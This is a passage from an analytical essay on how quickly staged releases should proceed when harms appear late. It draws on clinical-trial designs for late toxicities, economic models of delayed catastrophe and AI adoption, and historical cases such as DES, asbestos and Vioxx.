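The proportional weights are right only if toxicities are spread evenly. Otherwise the correct weight is the share of toxicities that would have appeared by time t. In one setting that Zhou and Ji simulate, 80% of toxicities occur in the last quarter of the window. If the other 20% are spread evenly over the first three quarters, a patient a quarter of the way through should count as 0.07 instead of 0.25, and the nine patients above amount to 3.4 instead of 4.5. A patient three quarters of the way through should count as 0.2 instead of 0.75. In Brock's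 example, nobody has got past 58% of the window, so if all toxicities came in the last 40%, the method would raise the dose even though the four patients provided no evidence.

The bandit algorithm PRUDENT-BANKER learned slowly because it allowed for the worst outcomes its missing reports could contain. Cheung and Chappell's method is faster because it assumes something about when harm appears, so its safety depends on how accurate that assumption is.

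Researchers who know when side effects tend to appear can build that timing into the weights. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) describes a lung cancer trial of olaparib with a one-year window for observing side effects. The team expected about half of the toxicities in the first three months, so a patient who reached three months counted as half a patient instead of a quarter.

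Most trials offer no way to check whether the weights were right. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, found 61 published trials that used the method. Thirty-three assumed that toxicities were spread evenly over time, and 35 did not report when their toxicities occurred. The trials that did report this had too few toxicities to tell.

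### Fast recruitment and pauses

Late toxicities harm more patients when a trial enrolls quickly, because more people receive a dose before researchers know its late effects. A trial that follows each patient for 26 weeks and admits one a week will have about 26 patients still under observation at any time. Polley (2011), in *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method*, found that fast enrollment combined with late toxicities made the method raise doses too aggressively and exposed a considerable number of simulated patients to toxic doses. Adding a rule that pauses recruitment made the method much safer with little loss of accuracy.

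Zhou and Ji describe several rules for pausing a trial. The simplest pauses it if no patient at the current dose has a final result. Another pauses it if too many patients at that dose, for instance more than half, don't yet have final results. A more refined rule pauses the trial if the probability that complete results would call for a lower dose than the next patient is about to get exceeds a limit, such as 25%. With a limit of zero, no patient ever gets a higher dose than the complete results would have justified, although random variation in those results can still make a toxic dose look safe. Zhou and Ji note that the choice of pause rule alone determines how fast the trial runs.

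Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest a quick test for whether a trial needs to pause for pending results. The trial team works out the next dose twice, first assuming that every patient still in follow-up will have a toxicity, and then assuming that none will. If the dose is the same both times, waiting cannot change the decision.

*Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials* (Bekele, Ji and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that stops recruitment when the predicted risk to future patients is too high and restarts it if further follow-up lowers the prediction. In simulations, this was safer than Cheung and Chappell's method, and the advantage was larger when recruitment was faster, but trials took longer. A pause can also last too long. For larger cancer trials with a planned pause before the final stage, *Accrual Suspensions in Seamless Phase II/III Trials* (Hu, Freidlin and Korn,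 2024) proposes a calendar limit on the pause.

### Eight designs compared

Barnett and colleagues tested eight trial designs that use data from patients whose follow-up is unfinished. They based their simulated trials on a real trial of a radioactive drug, with six doses and up to 30 patients in groups of three. Follow-up lasted three six-week cycles for each patient, and a new group joined every cycle. The acceptable risk was 30% in the first cycle, or 39.1% over all three. They simulated each design 5,000 times in each scenario.

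With few safety rules in place, accuracy depended heavily on which dose was right. When the lowest dose was right, a version of Cheung and Chappell's method with a two-parameter curve found it in 87% of trials and the original in 80%. The worst design found it in 41% and gave an average of 14 patients per trial too high a dose. When the fourth dose was right, that same design did best, finding it in 62% of trials, while both versions of Cheung and Chappell's method fell below 30%. Even a benchmark that had full information on how every patient would react to every dose found the fourth dose only half the time. In another scenario, the first-cycle risk jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth, and most designs gave the two doses to similar numbers of patients.

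Barnett and colleagues then added the stopping rules that a real trial would have. The table shows each design's average trial length across four scenarios and how often it stopped the trial because the lowest dose appeared unsafe.

| Design | Length (weeks) | Stopped when the lowest dose was acceptable | Stopped when every dose was too toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and Chappell's method | 45 | 42% | 63% |
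| The same with a two-parameter curve | 39 | 50% | 73% |
| Separate risk estimate for each cycle | 46 | 11% | 29% |
| Model of severity grades | 41 | 26% | 50% |
| Combined score for type and severity | 29 | 25% | 72% |
| Interval rules using follow-up time (TITE-BOIN) | 38 | 28% | 48% |
| Interval rules using follow-up time (TITE-mTPI2) | 57 | 30% | 51% |
| Interval rules using best and worst cases (R-mTPI2) | 63 | 32% | 53% |

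Most designs that reliably stopped dangerous trials also stopped many acceptable ones. The combined score appeared to avoid this problem, but it tended to end trials too early and settle on too low a dose. Barnett and colleagues rank the design with separate estimates for each cycle first overall, and the two-parameter version of Cheung and Chappell's method second. That order should be reversed if the priority is to avoid harm during the trial, because the top-ranked design failed to stop 71% of the trials in which no dose was safe. Those trials treated 14 patients on average.

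All eight designs save time. Cheung and Chappell's method took 45 weeks with about 17 patients. Waiting 18 weeks for each group of three would have taken roughly 100 weeks for the same number of patients.

However, these simulations are a mild test of late harm because they did not include the dangerous case, in which toxicities cluster at the end. The risk in each cycle was a third of the risk in the one before, so 77% of toxicities at the target dose came in the first cycle. The method counted a patient who had completed that cycle as a third of a patient, when the correct figure was about three quarters, which makes it too cautious.

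### Running such a trial

Van Werkhoven and colleagues report that a team's first trial of this kind takes several months to design, often before the team has a grant. Once the trial starts, the team has to choose a dose every time a patient joins, but hospitals sometimes enter their data after considerable delays. If a hospital hasn't yet reported a patient's toxicity, the calculation counts that patient as free of toxicity and gives them more weight each week. The Netherlands Cancer Institute therefore keeps a small separate database with only the data needed for the next dose decision.

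Incomplete treatment causes a similar problem, because a patient who stopped taking the drug provides little evidence about its long-term safety. When patients in the olaparib trial had taken less than 80% of the planned amount, any toxicity still counted in full, but those without a toxicity received weight only for the time up to their last day on the full dose.

Yin and colleagues reconstructed a pancreatic cancer trial whose rules required two patients to complete nine weeks at one dose before anyone received a higher one. The fifth patient received a higher dose when only the first had finished. The trial's paper does not explain why, but Yin and colleagues suggest that the team may have accepted a total of 18 weeks of follow-up spread over several patients. That would be a poor substitute if harm came late, because short follow-up can miss late harm however many patients it includes.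 The trial lasted 75 weeks, and waiting for complete results would have extended it to 162.

For reasons like these, van Werkhoven and colleagues advise teams never to follow the model blindly. Doctors can refuse a recommended increase, and most trials set minimum requirements that apply regardless of the model's output. In the olaparib trial, at least three patients had to spend three months each on a dose before anyone got a higher one.

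### From trials to AI releases

None of these works discusses AI, so the comparison with releasing a model is only an analogy. The trials' methods for tracking patients carry over best. A developer could record when each person started using a model and count someone a quarter of the way through the expected delay as only a fraction of an unharmed person. Before a staged release, it could also decide how many people with still-unknown outcomes should halt the next stage.

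But the fraction is meaningless without a known window, which doctors choose from experience with similar treatments in the same disease. If the window is a year and the harm takes two, everyone who completes the year counts as fully safe. No comparable experience exists for most of the delayed harms that people fear from AI.

Doctors in a trial also examine a known group of patients on a schedule. But AI users can stop using a system without telling anyone, and some of the people at risk never use it.

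Cheung and Chappell's method assumes that risk rises with the dose, which lets it use results at one dose to estimate the risk at another. That assumption is already in doubt for some newer cancer drugs. Wages and colleagues cite a review of thirteen trials of immunotherapy antibodies in which only one trial found any dose-limiting toxicities. The US Food and Drug Administration started Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose cancer doses. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* that the project encourages companies to compare several doses directly and consider late and milder side effects, not just look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. For AI, it is unclear what would count as the dose. More users, longer daily use and greater freedom to act without supervision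 could each count as a higher dose, but they need not raise the same risk, so a clean record on one is little evidence about the others.

Finally, the drug stays the same throughout the trial, so what happens to the first patient in month six is evidence about what will happen to the last patient. An AI developer may have replaced its model twice by then.

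## How much should a quiet period reassure us, and how fast should the next step come?

Suppose an AI developer has released several versions of a model, no serious harm has appeared, and it must decide whether to release another. How much the quiet period should lower its estimate of the danger depends on how long ago it released each version and how long the harm would take to appear.

Liski and Salanié (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, though they do not discuss AI. Their opening example is the Greenland ice sheet, which will start to melt much faster once warming passes an unknown level. Melting lags so far behind warming that the world may have passed that level in the 1970s without anyone knowing.

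### An unseen threshold

In the model, a planner controls a quantity called the *stock*, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people with a virus. For AI, the stock might be the share of a market that relies on one system. Once the stock passes a threshold, a catastrophe becomes inevitable. The planner knows only roughly where the threshold is, and sees no sign of having crossed it until the catastrophe arrives, after a delay of unknown length.

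Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. The ice gets thinner farther from the shore, and at some point it cracks, but in their model the skater cannot hear the crack. The skater can still turn back until the ice breaks, and how bad the accident is depends on how far out the skater is then.

The *legacy of the past* is the probability, given that nothing has happened yet, that earlier steps have already set off the catastrophe. For a planner who moves in separate steps, it is

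legacy = A / (A + B)

A = the sum over all steps of (chance that the step crossed the threshold) × e^(−t/m)

B = the chance that no step crossed it

where t is the time since the step and m is the average delay. (The paper has an integral instead of a sum because its stock rises continuously.) The factor e^(−t/m) is the chance that a catastrophe set off t years ago would still not have arrived. Each quiet month shrinks A and leaves B alone, so the legacy falls. A new step adds a term to A at full weight.

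Suppose a release had a 10% chance of setting off some harm, and the harm takes two years to appear on average, with a constant chance of appearing at any time until it does. A harm that had been set off would have a 78% chance of still being hidden after six months. After six quiet months, the chance that the release has set off a hidden harm is therefore 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.9), or 8.0%, down only two percentage points. It falls to 3.9% after two quiet years and 0.9% after five.

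These figures assume an exponential delay, which Liski and Salanié chose to keep the mathematics tractable. Under this assumption, a catastrophe already under way has the same chance of arriving each month if it has not arrived yet, so silence is slightly reassuring from the first day. Many harms do not follow this pattern. If a harm cannot appear for at least a year, a quiet first year gives no information about whether it is coming. The table compares three assumptions about the delay, all for a step with a 10% chance of harm.

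| Quiet time since the step | Average delay of 2 years | At least 1 year, then 1 more on average | Average delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 1 year | 6.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 years | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| 5 years | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.3% |

If harms cannot appear before some minimum delay, silence during that delay is no reassurance, but silence after it is more informative. Misjudging the average delay is a more serious error, because a slow harm and no harm look the same for years. If a planner thinks average delays of two years and ten years are equally likely, the legacy after five quiet years should be 3.7%. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the ten-year possibility, since the silence has mostly ruled out the two-year one.

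Some harms have no average delay for deciding how long to wait, because they appear only under certain conditions. If an electricity forecast fails only in severe winters, five mild winters without a failure are no reason to trust it more.

### Several releases in a row

Developers rarely take one step and wait. Suppose a developer makes four releases half a year apart, each with its own 10% chance of setting off harm that takes two years on average. Just after the fourth, if nothing has gone wrong, the first three still carry risks of 5.0%, 6.3% and 8.0%, and the new one carries 10%. The chance that at least one has set off harm is about 26%. Ignoring the silence altogether would give 34%, so a year and a half without incident has bought eight points. (If the releases all approach one shared threshold, as in Liski and Salanié's model, and each has a 10% chance of crossing it if the earlier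 ones did not, the figure is about 27%.)

Spacing matters. With a year between releases, the figure just after the fourth would be 21%, and with two years it would be 15%.

If the developer kept releasing every six months, the chance of hidden harm just after each release would climb towards 39%, even if no harm had ever appeared. This assumes that every new release carries the same 10% risk. After ten quiet years the developer might be justified in lowering that estimate, because harm from the earliest releases would very probably have appeared by then, but only if the new releases resemble the old ones.

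### When to go on and when to turn back

A high legacy might seem an obvious reason for caution. Liski and Salanié prove that it can also be a reason to go faster, depending on what the planner can still do about the damage. Their result compares three levels of the stock:

- QN is the level to aim for if no catastrophe were possible.
- QD is the level to aim for if the planner knew that a catastrophe was on its way.
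- QE is the level at which another step would stop being worth the risk, if the planner knew that no catastrophe was on its way.

Let g(Q) be the net gain from raising the stock slightly above Q and holding it there, leaving catastrophes aside. Let D(Q) be the damage if the catastrophe arrives when the stock is Q, and D′(Q) the damage that one more unit of stock would add. Let h(Q) be the chance, per unit of stock, that the next small step crosses the threshold when no earlier step has. The three levels then solve

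QN: g(Q) = 0

QD: g(Q) = κ × D′(Q)

QE: g(Q) = κ × h(Q) × D(Q)

In the equation for QD, the planner weighs the gain against making a coming catastrophe worse, and in the equation for QE, against causing one. The factor κ is 1/(1 + ρm), where ρ is the planner's discount rate and m is the average delay. At a discount rate of 4% a year, κ is 0.93 for an average delay of two years and 0.56 for twenty. Delay alone makes the planner bolder because discounting gives late harm less weight, as it did in the constrained decision process.

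Earlier economists mostly made one of two extreme assumptions. Some assumed that the catastrophe was already on its way, so only QD mattered. Others assumed no delay, so every quiet day proved the current level safe and the legacy was always zero. A safe-exploration algorithm that treats a level as safe because no harm has been observed makes the second assumption. Under that assumption, a planner who has reached a level between QE and QN has no reason to retreat, because the level is known to be safe.

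**Fatalism.** QE lies below QD when cutting back would do little to limit the damage. A planner who starts from a low level then never lowers the stock, and stops raising it somewhere between QE and QD. At the stopping point, with legacy π,

g(Q) = κ × [(1 − π) × h(Q) × D(Q) + π × D′(Q)]

The higher π is at that point, the closer the planner goes to QD. If the loss is probably coming anyway, the planner might as well collect the benefits while they last.

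When the damage depends heavily on the stock at the moment the catastrophe arrives, QD lies below QE, and a planner with a high legacy reduces the stock to limit the damage. If the catastrophe doesn't come, the legacy fades and the planner gradually raises the stock again. The stock stops at its previous peak if that was above QE, and otherwise settles at QE. A higher initial legacy makes the reduction last longer but doesn't change the final level.

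Liski and Salanié illustrate both results with a simulated epidemic that may overwhelm the health system. In one version, a breakdown triples the discounted cost of deaths per infected person. A planner who starts at 32 infections lets the number grow to a level between QE (50) and QD (110), and that level is higher if the legacy is higher. In the other version, the breakdown multiplies that cost by about 19. The planner starts at 230 infections, imposes a complete lockdown, relaxes it as the legacy fades, and ends at 230 again.

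Their carbon example gives a rule that can be applied by hand. Suppose each unit of emissions brings a benefit of 1 and adds v to the damage if a catastrophe comes, and κ is 0.93. If v is below about 1.08, the planner is in the fatalist case and, once the legacy exceeds some critical level, should emit as much as possible forever, which makes the catastrophe certain. If v is 5 and the stock is already above QE, the planner should retreat when the legacy exceeds about 22% and otherwise stay put. A developer's legacy would be below that threshold after one release (10%) and above it after four (26%).

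A pattern of stopping and resuming also appears when the delayed news may be good. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models rival investors whose research pays off only after a lag. They alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks, and the breaks disappear when the lag is short enough.

Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, which resembles believing in a high legacy in the fatalist case. Finland and Norway imposed strict measures early, as if they could still prevent the worst. By late 2022, immunity in the three countries had converged, and their excess deaths over the three years were comparable. This after-the-fact interpretation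 is a weak test of the model, because a high legacy would instead have justified a stricter lockdown if Sweden had thought that fewer infections would limit the damage.

### Which AI harms leave room for a retreat?

The model's main distinction applies to AI better than its numbers do. It is between damage that depends on how much people are using a system when the harm surfaces and damage that depends on something nobody can reduce by then.

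Companies can still reduce the harm from the flawed payment code in the first section after they have put it into use. If a developer suspects that its assistant has been writing insecure code, companies can find and replace that code before an intruder exploits it, and every system they repair reduces the eventual loss. But withdrawing the assistant would not be enough, because the code it has already written would keep running in systems the developer doesn't control.

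In Liski and Salanié's model, once the stock has passed the threshold, the planner can reduce the damage but cannot prevent the catastrophe. In the trading example, even after too many firms have started using the model, they can still prevent the crash if enough of them stop using it before the next dip in prices.

Published model weights are closer to the fatalist case. Weights are the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. If someone will eventually use a copy to cause harm, the developer gains little by removing the download page. Leaked personal data is similar.

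A developer in this position still has a reason not to release another model. Liski and Salanié's planner faces a single, final catastrophe, but a developer can cause several separate harms, and the next would be just as bad even if an earlier one is already on its way.

Effects on people's skills fall in between. If pupils stop using a tutor that has weakened their writing, they may recover some of what they lost. If they don't recover, the damage depends on their highest past use, and cutting back doesn't help. Liski and Salanié note that a model in which damage depends on the highest past level would rule out mitigation by assumption. Stopping further growth in use could still be worthwhile, because it would spare pupils who haven't started.

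Retreat also requires someone who can carry it out. The planner in the model can lower the stock at will, within a speed limit. But Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The request implies that those tools do not yet exist.

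### Letting time reveal the risk

Economists who have modelled the pace of AI adoption disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns that AI is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that adoption should usually be gradual. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology will lead to a disaster with probability μ, after an exponentially distributed delay with rate λ per year. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

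As long as no disaster arrives, the belief that one is coming falls according to

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

This is the same curve as for a single step taken in year zero. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20% and the average delay is twenty years. After ten quiet years μ is 13%, after twenty 8.4%, and after forty 3.3%. They also assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and that a sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, compared with 2% for the old technology.

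Faster progress leads to slower adoption here for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm if it could not be withdrawn. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little by comparison. The result holds at long horizons when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

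The example is more cautious than its summary figures suggest. Under its formula, no sector adopts the new technology for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or about 9 years in the faster one. Much of that wait comes from the assumption that the two technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. If the new technology started 30% ahead in the slower-growth case, a few sectors would adopt it at once, and all would have it after about 33 years instead of 43.

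The precaution also depends on whether adoption can be reversed. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, each should adopt the new one as soon as it became more productive. When sectors might be unable to switch back, private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman propose slowing adoption with taxes or temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors.

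The most disputable assumption is that the timing of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that society can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which a few skilled people can demonstrate. It is much less plausible for harms that require exposure, such as an assistant weakening its users' judgment, because these cannot appear until people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may speed up learning and leave the question to later work. A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies, and *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that weak but growing optimism can then lead to extremely large losses. Hard caps on early activity guard against this danger.

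### Learning by use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that waiting reveals little because misinformation, disruption to education and job losses are hard to assess until people use AI in the real world. Laboratory tests may detect a direct effect but miss what happens when millions of people adjust to a technology and to one another. If only use can reveal a harm, we learn nothing about it by delaying adoption, and we postpone the benefits.

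His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it by the end of the first period is x. After a period without bad news, the belief that AI is harmful falls from μ to

μ̃ = μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

With no adoption, the belief stays where it was. With full adoption, silence reduces it to zero.

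If society can reverse adoption, even a pessimist may want to adopt AI fully. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below 25%. At a prior of 30%, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2. But it also reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, and the 70% chance that it is harmless is worth 0.63 in the second period. Full adoption therefore pays for any μ up to (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. Here that is 39%. (The draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, but solving its own expression for the expected payoff gives a plus.)

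If society cannot reverse adoption, bad news comes too late to help those who have already adopted. The table shows the best level of first-period adoption in Gans's model with these numbers.

| Prior belief that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

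As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, irreversibility slows adoption by an optimist who puts the chance of harm at 20%. A mild pessimist who puts it at 26% still adopts some of the technology in order to learn, and would adopt none without that reason.

Gans is less enthusiastic about speed than the headline result implies. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an opinion piece, recommended more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a related conclusion by considering a regulator who first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox (a restricted trial).

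### If use reveals harm only later

Delay weakens the case for learning by use, because Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm before the next decision. A small change to his formula removes that assumption. It is not part of his paper. Let q be the share of harms that show before the next decision, so that the chance of discovering a harmful AI is q × x instead of x. The updated belief becomes

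μ̃ = μ(1 − qx) / (μ(1 − qx) + 1 − μ)

With a prior of 30% and full adoption, silence lowers the belief to 0 if q is 1, to 18% if q is 0.5, and only to about 26% if q is 0.2. A q near 0.2 is not extreme, since q is 0.22 if harm takes two years on average, with an exponential delay, and decisions come every six months.

This affects the decision as well as the belief. In the example above, adoption is worthwhile in the second period only if the belief is below 25%. When q is 20%, a quiet first period leaves it at 25.5%, so the planner should still give up AI. The planner has risked harm for an experiment whose result could not change the decision. At a prior of 30%, full adoption is worthwhile only if q is at least 47%. If the average delay is two years and the benefit and damage per period stay the same, this requires about fifteen months between decisions. A model with more than two periods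 would favor adoption more, since harm missed in one period could show in the next.

At full adoption, the formula is also the same as the one Gans uses for laboratory learning, with q in place of the laboratory's chance of finding harm. Once everyone uses a system, only time can add information. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem when harm is late, because nothing can be learned about such a harm without use, and very little can be learned soon after use begins.

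Gans describes a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but has broader effects on behaviour once people use it widely. He argues that faster adoption would reveal those effects sooner. That is right if the effects depend on how many people use the algorithm, but if they depend on how many years each person uses it, faster adoption only increases the number of people affected by the time anyone finds out.

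Delay also makes adoption harder to reverse. A company can switch off an assistant in an afternoon, but harm already forming in its users will still surface, so for those users adoption was irreversible from the start. When harms appear late, the table's irreversible column may therefore apply even to a policy that would be reversible if harms appeared quickly. In that column, a planner with a prior of 30% should adopt nothing.

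How much speed helps depends most on whether any cases appear early. Suppose an AI system eventually harms one user in a hundred, after two years on average, and investigators notice and trace every case. If the delay is exponential, a million people who start today will produce about 400 cases within a month. Those cases would quickly reveal the harm, and Gans's argument would hold, although about 10,000 of the million people would eventually be harmed. But if no case can appear in the first year, there will be none in that month. A group of 10,000 people who started two years earlier would already have produced about 63 cases under either assumption, and about 100 of them would eventually be harmed.

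## How were long-latency harms found in the past?

A delayed harm is discovered only if someone notices the cases and traces them to a cause that may be decades old. Doctors and factory inspectors have done this several times, through good records or luck.

### A rare cancer in one hospital

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and about 4.8 million pregnant women in the United States took it. Some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer about twenty years later.

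Between 1966 and 1969, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst treated seven young women with this cancer at Massachusetts General Hospital, which had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under fifty. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*, one patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES and wondered whether it was connected to the illness. Herbst and two colleagues tested the idea in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). They added an eighth patient from elsewhere and matched each patient with four healthy women born at the same hospital as her within five days of her birth. They then asked all forty mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages.

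Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of all seven users falling among the patients' mothers would be about 1 in 2.3 million. (UChicago Medicine's account puts one DES user among the 32. That conflicts with the count of none in Ibarreta and Swan, in *The DES story*, but even with one the chance would be only about 1 in 300,000.)

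The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against DES in pregnancy seven months after the paper appeared. The Dutch health ministry took until 1974 and the French authorities until 1977, and some Spanish doctors may have kept prescribing it until 1983.

Ibarreta and Swan call the discovery a "fortuitous accident". Massachusetts General had used a lot of DES because two of the drug's early advocates ran their first experiments there. If the seven patients had gone to seven different hospitals, each hospital would have had one odd case. The cancer affects fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters, so a study that followed 1,000 of them for twenty years would probably have found one case or none.

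The rare cancer led researchers to much more common injuries from DES, including malformations of the daughters' uteruses and miscarriages and premature births in their own pregnancies. Ibarreta and Swan doubt that anyone would have connected these to the drug without the cancer, because miscarriages have many causes and doctors could see some of the tissue changes only in a special examination.

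Regulators could have acted on DES much earlier, without knowing about its delayed harms. In 1953 a large placebo-controlled trial found that it did not prevent miscarriage, and a drug with no benefit can be withdrawn without proof of harm. Doctors kept prescribing DES for almost two more decades.

### Two cancers from the same dust

Asbestos causes several diseases with different delays, so its history lets us compare how people found them. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later, a patient told the London doctor Montague Murray that he was the only one still alive of the ten people working in his room when he started at an asbestos factory. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906, but as Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos*, nobody checked the patient's account.

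The first health survey of asbestos workers followed in 1930. It found lung scarring in 66% of those who had done the work for twenty years or more, and in none of those with less than four years. A survey of recent recruits would therefore have found no scarring. The 66% figure was probably too low, because the survey covered only current employees and so missed people who had left through illness. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report, and had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

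Asbestos also causes lung cancer, usually after 20 to 25 years, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. Experts accepted the cause of mesothelioma more quickly, even though the disease takes longer to appear. In 1955 Sleggs, a South African doctor, noticed several of these very rare tumours near asbestos mines and sent some to Wagner, a pathologist. The two men reconstructed the patients' lives by talking to families and colleagues. *Diffuse pleural mesothelioma and asbestos exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (1960) describes 33 patients, 32 of whom had probably been exposed to asbestos. By 1964 most experts agreed that asbestos was the cause.

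Reports linking asbestos to lung cancer began in the 1930s. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with twenty years' exposure at one English factory had ten times the expected risk of the disease. The British government took another thirty years to start compensating workers for lung cancer from asbestos, and then only if they also had scarred lungs. Companies resisted both findings, but the link to lung cancer was also harder to see because smoking was causing so much of the disease that the asbestos cases no longer stood out. German authorities had accepted the link by 1938, when lung cancer was much less common.

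Old records helped too. The London Hospital had kept tissue samples for fifty years, and a pathologist who examined them confirmed 83 mesotheliomas. Newhouse and Thompson (1965) then traced where the patients had lived and worked. Of the 76 with known histories, more than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. In the United States, a manufacturer refused to show its records to the physician Irving Selikoff, so he used a trade union's records instead.

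Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, almost forty years after the South African paper. Gee and Greenberg attribute part of the delay to the "latency lacuna". Factories kept reducing the dust, so new evidence always reflected conditions twenty or more years old, and companies could reply that current workers were much safer. Nobody could prove otherwise without waiting another twenty to forty years. Similarly, when evidence of harm comes from a model that an AI developer has since replaced, the developer can reply that its current model is much safer.

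### A common disease and a randomised trial

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to blame a painkiller, since heart attacks were already the leading cause of death in America, as Karha and Topol observe. Randomised trials were needed to reveal the added risk.

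In 2000, a trial compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients, and more of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the investigators suggested the second explanation. Almost four years later, a three-year trial with a placebo group, APPROVe, showed that rofecoxib was causing them. Merck was running that trial to find out whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. It withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

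### A registry, and an injury visible at birth

Metal-on-metal hip implants had a metal ball that moved in a metal socket. In some models, the surfaces shed particles that destroyed the surrounding tissue over several years. Pain and loosening happen with every kind of hip implant, so a single surgeon could easily have put them down to bad luck.

DePuy's ASR, the worst of these implants, went on sale in 2003. Australia's national joint registry had recorded hip replacements and repeat operations by brand since 1999, and in 2007 it reported that ASR patients were having unusually many repeat operations. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in August 2010, when figures from England and Wales showed that 12% to 13% of ASR patients had needed another operation within five years. The Australian registry routinely compared every brand with the others, so it could detect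 the problem without anyone suspecting the ASR in advance.

Thalidomide, a sedative, had a much shorter latency. Women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth months later to babies with missing or shortened limbs. The injury was so unusual that two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked it to the drug in 1961. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide within two weeks of Lenz's warning, but by then it had been on sale for four years.

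### Disputed latencies

Claims about latency can help defend a dangerous product as well as expose one. Merck's researchers reported in the 2005 APPROVe paper that the extra risk from rofecoxib (Vioxx) became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. Patient Care Online's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* notes that Merck and its lawyers embraced this threshold. If it was right, the drug could not be blamed for a heart attack in someone who had taken it for only a year.

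The claim depended on a test of whether the *hazard ratio*, here the rate of heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib divided by the rate on placebo, changed during the trial. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* explains that the researchers had planned to run the test on the logarithm of time but ran it on time itself. This matters because a logarithmic scale stretches out the early months, so that the interval from month 1 to month 3 is as long as the interval from month 12 to month 36.

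In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the paper and removed the sentence that described the two groups as similar for the first 18 months. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant wrote that one could not conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* reported that the risk had been raised throughout treatment, but the correction meant only that the trial had not proved the risk started late. The trial's final analysis in 2008, which MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* covered, found too few events to say when the risk began, though the data were compatible with an early increase. Stronger evidence came from Oxford researchers, who found a higher risk from the start of treatment in a trial where patients took the drug for a median of 7.4 months.

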